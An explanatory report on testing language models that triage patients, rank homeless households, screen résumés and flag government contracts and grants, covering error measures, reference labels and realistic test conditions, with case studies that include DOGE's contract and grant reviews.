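# Testing language models that rank or classify cases where errors affect safety or resources, under the conditions of real use

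## How a language model's output becomes a decision

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and produces text in response to input text, called the prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the most familiar use, but organisations also prompt language models with a document about one patient, job applicant, household, contract or online post, and use the resulting label or score to help decide what happens next. Testing such a system means finding out how often its outputs lead to wrong decisions and how much harm or waste those decisions cause.

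A language model can classify cases or rank them. When it classifies, it assigns each case (one patient, one applicant) to a category such as "emergency" or "not an emergency". When it ranks, it puts the cases in order, so that someone with ten interviews or twenty beds to give can start at the top. Many systems do both, since a score from 0 to 100 can be used to order cases and, with a cut-off, to label them.

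The running example is emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency when they arrive. Nurses do this with the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (*Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?*, University of California, San Francisco, 2024). In the example, a hospital adds a language model to the triage desk. The model reads what staff know about each new arrival and recommends either immediate treatment or the ordinary queue.

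### Where organisations use such systems

In health care, much of the use comes from patients. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, and seven in ten of the American health conversations take place outside clinic hours, when patients often have to decide whether to wait until morning. Hospitals are adopting AI too. The Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites (Hughes, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, 2026).

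Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary widely. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by the résumé company Resume Genius, 79% said their companies use AI somewhere in hiring, and 35% named screening or ranking applications (Bramwell, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). Rework, citing the human-resources association SHRM, puts the share of organisations with AI in recruiting at 27%. The surveys covered different groups, and because "AI in hiring" can mean no more than scheduling interviews, the 35% figure is more relevant to ranking.

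Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI in the 2025 inventories of 41 US federal agencies. The inventories cover all kinds of AI, not only language models. Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact, meaning that the output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information on risk controls, which include testing before deployment. FedScoop found in the inventories that a branch of the US health department had deployed two tools to identify grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes.

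Language model systems for fraud detection and content moderation are harder to count, because a company that publishes how it catches fraud helps fraudsters evade detection. Gabani (2026) collected 49 relevant sources in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, but warned against counting them as 49 systems in production.

### Seven steps from record to consequence

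Between a patient's arrival and that patient's treatment, a case passes through seven steps.

1. The record. A nurse notes the main complaint, the pulse, the temperature and some history, and the hospital may hold older notes.
2. The text shown to the model. Software picks out part of the record and puts it into the prompt. The model cannot use what the software leaves out.
3. The instructions. The rest of the prompt sets the task, the criteria and the form of the answer.
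4. The output. This is a label, a score or a probability, often with a written reason.
5. The decision rule. The hospital fixes what each output triggers, for instance a page to a doctor for any score above 30.
6. The human reviewer. A nurse or doctor sees the recommendation and accepts it, overrides it or ignores it.
7. The consequence. The patient gets a bed at once or waits two hours, and is better or worse off for it.

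Stanford Health Care in California uses a language model to help identify surgical patients whose medical conditions are complicated enough that a hospital physician should look after them jointly with the surgeons. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process in live use. For each patient due for surgery the next day, the software gives OpenAI's model o3-mini the anaesthesia note, the medication list and a fixed set of criteria. The model returns "Affirmative", "Maybe" or "Negative" with an explanation, and either of the first two counts as a flag. A physician reviews the resulting list and records whether joint care is likely. Between September 2025 and February 2026 the tool processed 6,193 cases and flagged 1,582 (26%).

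The errors arose throughout the chain. Physicians left feedback on 1,077 cases, and in 19 they wanted a patient whom the tool had passed over. Wang and colleagues reviewed all 19 charts. In two, the model answered "Negative" although the chart clearly met the criteria. In seven, the written criteria were incomplete. Two had unfinished anaesthesia notes, two involved complications that began after triage, and in the remaining six the physician had misjudged the case or clicked the wrong button. The team that classified these errors also built the tool and so had some motive to clear the model, but even a generous correction for this would leave most of the 19 cases outside step 4.

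### The part that a benchmark tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with reference answers, against which researchers score models. An ordinary benchmark tests the output (step 4). Its designers prepare the text and instructions in place of steps 2 and 3, and the record they supply is complete and tidy. Usually no one reviews the output, and researchers score it as if it were the decision.

One trial gives an estimate of how much this matters. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a randomised trial in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient and what to do about it. Given a full description written by doctors, the models alone identified the condition 95% of the time. When people consulted the models in conversation, the figure was 34%, no better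 than for people without a model. Raman and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. Replacing the doctors' wording with patients' own lowered accuracy to 83%, and also spreading the exchange over several turns lowered it to 64%. They attribute the remaining 30 points, about half of the total loss, to factors that no set of test conversations can contain, chiefly that a person, not the model, makes the final choice. They acknowledge that the split depends on the order in which the conditions are changed, and other trials would give other numbers.

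Triage has a version of the problem at step 2. Most tests give the model the nurse's completed record, although the nurse had to judge urgency during the conversation. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations for six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*. They measured agreement with the correct urgency level on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, with larger penalties for larger errors. The best model scored 0.70 on completed records. In a further test, the models read 50 conversations in instalments and chose when to commit to an urgency level. The best model scored 0.30 on this test, while each of three experienced clinicians scored above 0.88. The models mostly settled on a level from the first few exchanges, and later information did not improve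 it. A language model wrote the 50 conversations, which is a real weakness of the test, but the six models also failed to improve with further turns on 50 conversations that clinicians wrote.

### The basic measures, with a thousand patients

Suppose 1,000 patients come to the imagined hospital and 20 of them are true emergencies. The prevalence, or the share of cases that belong to the class being looked for, is then 2%. The tool catches 96% of the emergencies (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 20% of the other patients (its false-alarm rate).

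| | Emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 196 | 215 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 784 | 785 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

So the tool flags about 215 patients, of whom about 19 are emergencies. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, is about 9%. A doctor who answers every alert will find about ten false ones for each real one, even though the tool misses almost no emergencies.

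Precision this low comes as much from the rarity of emergencies as from the tool. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested triage on 576 written cases, of which 64 (11%) were emergencies. On that set, a tool with the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of the invented example would flag about 164 cases, and about 61 of them would be real emergencies, a precision of more than a third. At Stanford, the false-alarm rate in use was higher, at 26%, but precision was 58% because well over a quarter of the reviewed patients needed joint care. Using a test set's precision to estimate the workload at a hospital with a different mix of patients will give the wrong answer, possibly by a factor of four.

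When a tool gives scores, someone must choose a threshold, the score above which the tool flags a case. A lower threshold catches more emergencies but raises more false alarms, so each threshold has its own sensitivity and false-alarm rate, which together are called the operating point. To judge the scores apart from any threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots all the operating points. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen emergency has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-emergency, with ties counted as half. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

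A high AUROC shows that a model ranks cases well, but not where its decision threshold lies. The models that Yamin and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99, close to perfect. Yet ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that reportedly ran on one of them, had caught only 48% of emergencies in an earlier test, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The other models in the comparison caught 94% or more, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) make the same distinction in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a review of 27 studies of triage technology. They pooled four of the studies to get an AUROC of 0.87 and cautioned that this does not establish an advantage at the thresholds clinicians use. Using assumed thresholds and prevalence, they project 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000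 emergency visits.

### Missed emergencies and scarce places

Whether a tool should flag a patient as an emergency does not depend on who else is in the waiting room, so a tester can score cases one by one and count the missed emergencies, focusing on the most serious. The main measure is sensitivity, read together with the false alarms that come with it. The cost ratio expresses a value judgement about how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

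Allocating a bed, a housing place or a grant is different, because giving it to one case means another goes without. The same application with a score of 70 could win a grant in a year when the other applications are weak and lose in a year when they are strong. Scoring cases one at a time will not reveal whether a place went to the wrong case. The tester needs the whole pool and the capacity, meaning the number of cases that the organisation can select, treat or review in a given period. The tester can then check which cases fill the available places, whether better candidates fell just below the line, and whether the same cases would be selected if the organisation ran the ranking again. Lowering the threshold does not help, because more cases qualify but the number of places stays the same.

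False alarms affect safety as well as resources when they use up staff capacity. If staff can promptly see only 100 of the 215 flagged patients, and take them in no particular order, they will reach about 9 of the 20 emergencies in time, even though the tool's sensitivity is 96%. The Duke pilot shows how easily a report can cover resources but not safety. The pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, which is a result about nurses' time. A safety result would be the number of urgent callers who waited longer than before.

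### What a realistic test has to match

Deployment conditions are the inputs, instructions, model version, mix of cases, capacity and human reviewers that the system runs with in real use. A test is realistic to the extent that it reproduces these conditions.

A test has to use the inputs and instructions that the live software assembles, including half-finished notes. The model version can also change the results substantially. When Wang and colleagues ran several OpenAI models through the same workflow on past cases, o3-mini found 91% of the eligible patients and GPT-4o-mini found 23%. Yamin and colleagues could not rerun the ChatGPT Health test because the version it used was no longer available and OpenAI had not disclosed that version's instructions.

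Precision depends on the mix of cases, as the example of the thousand patients showed, and test sets often have an artificial mix. Srirag and colleagues used roughly equal numbers of cases at each of the five urgency levels, which is sensible for comparing models but unlike any real waiting room. Capacity includes time and money. A fraud check that takes a minute is useless for a payment that must clear in a second, yet Gabani found that none of the 18 fraud sources in the survey cleanly reported the time or dollar cost per decision.

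The Stanford tool illustrates some of what can change between a test and real use. On 232 past cases, the better models had false-alarm rates of 1% to 5%, but in use the rate was 26%. These rates are not directly comparable, because the correct answers were set differently. Three reviewers agreed on the answers for the past cases after discussion, whereas in use the answer was one physician's decision during a working day. On the past cases, such everyday decisions had identified only 55% of the eligible patients, so some of the "false" alarms in use were probably patients whom the physician should have accepted. The physicians also recorded a verdict on only 17% of the cases that the tool processed. A test in which paid reviewers judge every case would therefore assume a level of attention that cannot be confirmed from the hospital's records.

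## What counts as the right answer

To count a model's errors, a tester needs a reference answer for each case, which is the label or outcome used to score the model's output. The same output can be right by one reference and wrong by another. Suppose a man comes to the hospital in the running example with an ache in his jaw. The triage nurse assigns him level 3 of 5, and a scoring formula based on his pulse and blood pressure puts him at low risk. Three emergency doctors who later read the nurse's notes choose level 2, which is more urgent, and that night a blood test shows a heart attack. A model that sent him to the ordinary queue would be right if scored against the nurse's level or the formula, but wrong if scored against the doctors' level or the blood test.

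| Reference answer | What it measures | Whose errors it contains | What agreement with it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official score | Where a case stands under an adopted rule | Those of the rule's designers and of the people who asked and answered the questions | The model reproduces the rule |
| Expert's judgement | What a trained person concludes from the information given | That expert's, including habits common to the profession | The model judges as that expert does |
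| Past decision | What an organisation did with the staff and places it had | Those of the decision-maker, plus the effects of shortage | The model would repeat past practice |
| Later outcome | What happened to the person afterwards | Those of whoever recorded it, plus the effects of any help the person received | The model predicts that event, under past treatment |

### Homelessness records in St. Louis

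*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2025) compared language models with official scores, caseworkers' past decisions and the choices of untrained people. American cities have far fewer housing places than households that need them. Many rank those households by vulnerability using a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which awards points for answers about health, safety and housing history. St. Louis also uses a second score for medical frailty. For 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people assessed between 2021 and 2024, the researchers had both scores, the raw answers and a record of who received intensive housing help.

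Because the records were confidential, the team used only models it could run on its own computers, which were the small Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. For about 40% of all pairs of households, the model read both sets of answers and chose which household should get transitional housing, a scarce longer-term programme. An algorithm then turned these choices into a single ranking. The team ran the procedure twice with each model and compared the rankings by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

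| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, run 1 against run 2 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, run 1 against run 2 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama against VI-SPDAT (each run) | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek against VI-SPDAT (each run) | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

The first two rows partly explain the others. As a rule of thumb, a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its correlation with itself when repeated. For Llama's ranking of families, that limit is about 0.36, even against a perfect reference. The prompt may have lowered agreement further, because it mentioned household need but did not tell the model to put the most vulnerable household first, which is the rule behind the VI-SPDAT.

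Neither the models nor the official scores predicted well who received housing. The VI-SPDAT had an AUROC of 0.69 for single adults, but only 0.53 for families and 0.51 for young people, hardly better than chance. The frailty score ranged from about 0.52 to 0.60 and the models from 0.51 to 0.62. Caseworkers use discretion, and much depends on which homes are free on the day, so no ranking of households could predict allocations very well. Llama's rankings of single adults had a slight negative correlation with the VI-SPDAT's, yet both predicted allocations better than chance, so agreement with one reference is a poor guide to agreement with another.

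To compare models with untrained people, Pokharel and colleagues gave eight mostly larger models, including GPT-4, ten pairs of published household descriptions that 458 online participants had judged in an earlier study. Each model judged each pair ten times. Given only the household details, the models answered consistently on any one pair, but they favoured the household more likely to become homeless again in some pairs and the one less likely to in others. The participants had done the same. Given only risk estimates, seven models consistently favoured the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 favoured the higher-risk one 94% of the time. Two cities using the same prompt and data could therefore end up with opposite policies if they bought different models. Resembling untrained people is weak evidence that a model is fit to allocate housing, since no city would let untrained people do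 it.

All these models are now old, and the two that ranked real households were tiny by current standards, so the study is a poor guide to how stable today's models are. Its finding about the official scores does not depend on the models, and other research also gives reasons to distrust the VI-SPDAT. *Chronically Inaccurate?* (Rehn, 2026) analysed 57,767 Utah records from the VI-SPDAT and related questionnaires. People of colour, men, older people and veterans received lower vulnerability scores than others, although they often faced higher risk. *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index* (Brown, Cummings and colleagues, 2018) found that VI-SPDAT totals did not significantly predict a return to homeless services, but Petry, Hsu and colleagues reported in the journal *Cityscape* that people with higher scores returned more often. OrgCode, the consultancy that co-created the questionnaire,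 began to phase it out in December 2020 and complained that communities had used it to make decisions it was only meant to assist.

A model that matched the VI-SPDAT perfectly would reproduce all these faults. It would also be unnecessary, because a spreadsheet can add up the points.

### When the labels contain mistakes

Suppose a triage model correctly classifies 95% of 1,000 patients as emergencies or non-emergencies, and the reference labels are wrong for 10% of them, independently of the model's errors. The model and the label are both right for 0.95 × 0.90 × 1,000 = 855 patients. They are both wrong for 0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 5 patients, and they agree on those too because there are only two categories. The model therefore matches 860 labels and appears 86% accurate, while a perfect model would appear 90% accurate.

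A tester who knows the labels' error rate *e* can calculate true accuracy as (apparent accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). Here that gives (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95.

The correction depends on the model's errors being independent of the labelling errors, and often they are not. Nurses and models may both underestimate young patients who look well. If all the model's errors fell on patients whose labels were also wrong, it would appear 95% accurate. A model that copied every labelling mistake would appear 100% accurate while being right only 90% of the time, and would score higher than the perfect model. So bad labels can cause models to be ranked in the wrong order, as well as lower their scores.

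Labelling errors distort measured accuracy most for rare classes. With 20 true emergencies among the 1,000 patients and a 10% error rate in both groups, labellers would mark 18 emergencies and 98 other patients as emergencies. A model that found exactly the 20 real emergencies would match only 18 of those 116 labels, an apparent sensitivity of 16%. Real labellers seldom mistake a sprained ankle for an emergency. But even if they mislabelled only 1% of the non-emergencies, and still 10% of the emergencies, the perfect model's apparent sensitivity would be below two-thirds.

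Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, tested models on three sets of patients whose labels came from different sources. The first contained teaching cases from the Emergency Severity Index handbook. The second contained 580 patients from a Korean hospital, whose urgency levels three experts had later reassigned. The third contained 1,000 patients from American hospital records, with the levels that nurses had assigned on arrival. The table gives the share of patients whom the model placed at exactly the reference level on the five-level scale.

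| | Handbook cases | Expert relabelling | Nurses' levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 79% | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 81% | 52% | 51% |
| GPT-4o, shown 40 similar past cases | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| o3-mini, plain prompt | 65% | 60% | 49% |

With plain prompts, o3-mini scored higher than GPT-4o against the experts' labels but lower against the nurses', so a hospital's choice between the two models would depend on which labels it used. Lee and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning lowered the score against the nurses' labels because those labels are often wrong. That may be so, but the Korean records also used a different urgency scale from the American ones and, unlike them, included a nurse's diagnosis. A tester would need both kinds of label for the same patients to isolate the effect of the labels.

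In the row with similar past cases, the examples included their recorded levels, so the model could have learned either better triage or the labellers' habits. The gain was larger with expert labels (20 points) than with nurses' levels (11), which suggests that it did not come mainly from copying nurses' mistakes.

If the experts who relabel cases know what later happened to the patient, they may mark the nurse and the model wrong for missing something that nobody could have known at triage. They should see only the information that was available then.

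### Cases on which experts disagree

Even careful experts disagree on some cases. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this disagreement limits how well even an expert can be expected to score on a test that treats the majority view as correct. If three of five experts choose the majority label, another expert of the same kind has about a 60% chance of choosing it too. On 100 such cases, that expert's expected accuracy is 60%, and the chance of reaching 80% is below 1 in 50,000. Tossing a coin would give about 50%, so these cases do little to distinguish experts from guessers or strong models from weak ones.

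Elangovan and colleagues checked this on 500 chest X-rays, each labelled by five radiologists. Three other radiologists matched the majority 95% of the time when at least four of the five agreed, and 63% of the time when they split three to two. For one finding, the presence of medical devices such as tubes, the level of agreement also changed how the models compared with the radiologists. The comparison used F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. On the clear cases, where at least four of the five agreed, the radiologists scored 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.22 lower. On the split cases, the radiologists fell to 0.72 while the models stayed at about 0.76. An average over all the X-rays would make the models look much closer to the radiologists than they are on the clear cases.

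A tester should have several experts label each case independently, keep all their votes, and report results separately for unanimous and divided cases. Another expert should judge the same cases to show what score is attainable. Having a senior doctor break ties does not remove the uncertainty, because a different senior doctor might have broken them the other way. Majority voting also hides disagreement (*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, 2026). Dropping the divided cases is worse, because leaving out borderline emergencies can considerably change a tool's measured miss rate.

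Triage cases often have a right answer that doesn't depend on the majority view, contrary to what the coin-toss argument assumes. The man with the aching jaw was having a heart attack regardless of how the doctors voted, and a lone dissenter may have been right. When experts disagree, it is worth checking what happened to the patient.

### Proxy labels and missing outcomes

Outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion, but organisations often fail to record the one they care about. Testers then use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the real one. In the best-known failure, American health systems used a commercial algorithm, not a language model, to choose patients for extra care. They wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted health care costs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*,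 found that less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same predicted costs. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A test that used costs as the reference could have missed the disparity.

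Selective labels are another problem: outcomes are known only for people whom an earlier decision selected. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. According to research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), testing credit models only on approved applicants misstates their accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. Lenders often fill the gap by estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid, mostly from the records of approved ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this practice, called reject inference. Reject inference works only to the extent that refused applicants resemble approved ones with similar records.

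Hiring data have the same gap. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company that rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés. They tested whether statistical models (again not language models) would choose better people to interview than the recruiters did. They counted a choice as good if the company went on to hire the person, but nobody can observe that outcome for applicants who were never interviewed, so they made the comparison in three ways.

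- They looked only at applicants who had interviews. Those whom the models scored highly were much more likely to get the job, while the recruiters' preferences had almost no relation to who got it. But the recruiters might already have removed the worst applicants.
- They reweighted the interviewed applicants to represent everyone. If people with a certain kind of résumé had a one in twenty chance of an interview, each one interviewed counts as twenty. On this estimate, the company would have hired 32% of the people chosen by a standard model, against 10% of those the recruiters chose. The estimate fails if recruiters reacted to something missing from the data, such as the name of a university.
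- They used the fact that the company assigned résumés to recruiters at random. If recruiters could spot weak applicants by signs missing from the data, the strict recruiters' choices should have turned out better than the lenient ones'. They did not.

The methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence. But being hired is a proxy for doing the job well, and Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a small group. The standard model would also have cut the share of Black and Hispanic people among interviewees from 9.4% to 4.2%. A second model, designed to favour applicants whose prospects were uncertain, would have raised that share to 24.3%, with a hiring rate of 27%. Interviewing such applicants also provides some of the outcomes that selective labels leave out.

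Even complete outcome data can mislead, because help changes the outcomes. In Rehn's Utah records, half of the people without a housing voucher returned to a shelter within 28 days, while the median for those in permanent supportive housing was 1,522 days. The two groups probably differed in other ways, but a gap that large must be partly due to the housing. If a model ranks a household as highly vulnerable, and the household gets a home and never returns to a shelter, a test based on returns will count the ranking as an error. Similarly, a correct warning about a patient can look like a false alarm if the patient recovers because a doctor came at once. Separating the risk from the effect of the help requires strong assumptions or a randomised trial.

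### Testing a résumé screener without a ground truth

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) construct pairs of résumés with a known answer, so they don't need expert opinions or outcomes. A sensible screener should prefer an applicant who has every relevant qualification the other has, plus one more, and should have no preference if their relevant qualifications are the same.

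1. A language model reads a real job advertisement and lists the required and the preferred qualifications.
2. It writes a base résumé that meets exactly the required ones.
3. It makes weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications at random, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred ones.
4. It makes equal pairs by copying and rewording the base résumé, then adding names, awards or memberships that signal different races or genders.
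5. The screener under test receives two résumés in random order and picks one or declares a tie.

The researchers used 186 advertisements for 25 job titles, and had both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write résumés in case a model favoured its own writing. They tested nine models on the resulting 2,361 unequal and 4,448 equal pairs.

When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one in 87% of the pairs Claude wrote and 93% of those Gemini wrote. GPT-5 did so in 83% and 90%, and GPT-4o-mini in 50% and 59%. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one in 99% of both sets. Most errors were unwarranted ties (93% for the median model), so most models seldom chose the worse applicant.

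Using both equal and unequal pairs prevents a screener from scoring well just by tending to pick a winner or tending to declare a tie. Llama 3.3 70B correctly declared a tie in 96% of the equal pairs for software engineers, but it found the better applicant in only 72% of the unequal ones. Lee and colleagues applied the idea behind the equal pairs to triage by changing only the sex and race in a patient's record. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average urgency level of 2.38 and White men 3.05, where 1 is the most urgent. A gap of that size is hard to justify medically, even though a patient's sex can matter to a diagnosis.

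Real applicants rarely differ so neatly. When one has more experience and another a better degree, the method cannot rank them, nor can it rule out circular preferences among such applicants. The models also picked the better software engineer 9 percentage points less often, on average, when Castleman and colleagues adapted real résumés from the online forum Reddit. The researchers describe a good result as necessary but not sufficient.

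The constructed answers can be wrong too. In one published example, the résumé meant to be stronger had an added university degree, and seven of eight models declared a tie, which the test counted as an error. But the advertisement asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", so an applicant with enough experience would have met the requirement without one. In another, the added qualification was a sentence about technical curiosity and passion, and six of nine models ignored it, as many recruiters would. The test treats everything in a job advertisement as relevant, so it repeats any errors the advertisement's writer made about what matters for the job.

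### Using several references

Several references are worth the expense when their errors come from different sources and a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences. For the triage tool, the main reference could be a panel of doctors who see only what the nurse saw. Later deaths and intensive-care admissions would help find emergencies that both the panel and the model had missed. The nurses' original levels would be a baseline, scored against the panel's answers in the same way as the model's, because the hospital needs to know whether the tool improves on current practice.

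A housing agency has to decide what it wants from a model before it can choose a reference to test it against. If it wants the model to apply an adopted rule, the score under that rule is the right reference. If it wants to house the people who would otherwise fare worst, it needs outcomes for people who received no help, with some correction for how caseworkers chose whom to help. Comparing the model with past allocations would show only how far it departs from current practice. The agency should report the results against each reference separately, because averaging agreement with a rule and accuracy about an outcome gives a number with no clear meaning.

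## The documents, instructions and answer format used in the test

Even with sound reference answers, a test will give misleading results if its documents, instructions or answer format differ from those in real use. Two American government projects from 2025 had faults in these areas, and an afternoon of testing would have exposed most of them.

### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

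In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, counted 76,000 of them. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a tool that used OpenAI models to label contracts "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. Lavingia finished the first version on the second day of the job. The news organisation ProPublica, which obtained the code, reported that the tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

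The software gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, which hold little more than summary information. The model had to extract details such as the contract's value, then decide whether the department needed the contract. The instructions exempted "direct patient care" but did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits" or give guidance on what a reasonable price would be. ProPublica found that the model flagged internet service for the department's offices because it was several layers removed from patients. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. For one contract, it returned "not found" in every field and flagged it anyway, on the assumption that the services were administrative. That contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients.

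Sorting the results by value would have revealed the invented amounts at once, because 1,100 real contracts do not all cost the same, and the true figures were in a public database. Submitting a contract with no text, to check whether the tool declines to judge it, would have exposed the fault behind the ceiling-lift error. To find out whether the first 10,000 characters are enough, the tester could run 50 contracts twice, once with the opening pages and once with the pages that describe the work, and count how many verdicts change. Lavingia had to use an older model and may not have been able to submit whole contracts, but could still have chosen better pages. To test the undefined terms, two contract officers could independently apply the written criteria to 30 contracts. If they often disagree, the criteria are too vague for a model as well.

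DOGE revised the prompt in response to errors, but ProPublica found that the revisions dealt only with contracts the tool had failed to flag. Correcting only that kind of error will produce a tool that flags too much.

Lavingia acknowledged mistakes, but said that department staff later corrected the values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all. If it had picked them at random, about 16 would have been among the 2,000 that the tool flagged, so two dozen is weaker evidence of the tool's influence than it looks. But the number could be higher, because the department had not released a full list.

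### Grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities

Two DOGE employees gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds museums, scholars and writers. For each grant, they asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" without defining DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*, reports from court filings that ChatGPT flagged the replacement of a North Carolina museum's heating and cooling system because better preservation would help give "greater access to diverse audiences".

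The words "at all" make even a remote connection count. DOGE put 1,163 grants through ChatGPT, which flagged 1,057 of them (91%). DOGE kept 42, so about 96% lost funding. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) gives totals of more than 1,400 grants cancelled and about 40 from the Biden administration spared. By those totals, about 97% were terminated, six points more than the share the model flagged.

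ChatGPT's answers did not decide every case. At least 64 grants lost their funding even though ChatGPT had answered "No". The agency's acting chairman wrote to DOGE that many of the projects were harmless when it came to promoting DEI, but noted that DOGE also wanted to reduce the deficit.

On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled the terminations unconstitutional and permanently blocked them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026), she found that DOGE had no authority to end the grants, that it had penalised viewpoints protected by the First Amendment, and that it had violated equal protection by cutting funding merely because characteristics such as race or religion were present. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied, according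 to Collins, that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument".

A simple test would have shown how little ChatGPT's answers meant, although a better prompt would not have made the terminations lawful. ChatGPT flagged two of the eleven grants for heating and cooling equipment, and comparing all eleven would have shown that its answers depended on incidental phrases in the descriptions. A tester could also have replaced "relate at all to" with a written definition and counted how many of 50 answers changed. ChatGPT also flagged an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. Deleting "Jewish" from the description and asking again would have shown whether ChatGPT was reacting to the mention of a group.

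### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and the service's first independent safety test led to a dispute over how much of the result came from the test's instructions.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as pulse and laboratory results. They submitted these 60 written cases, or vignettes, under 16 conditions, which combined the patient's race and gender with whether someone had played down the symptoms and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. That made 960 responses. Each message told ChatGPT Health to use only the information given, to explain itself in at most 150 words, to state its confidence and to choose one of four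 letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

If it would normally ask a question first, it had to choose a letter anyway.

ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent letter than D in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), an error that researchers call under-triage. All 64 responses came from two scenarios, with 32 responses each. It under-triaged an asthma attack 28 times and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, 5 times. In most of the other serious scenarios, such as suspected appendicitis, either C or D counted as correct, so those scenarios could not reveal a missed emergency.

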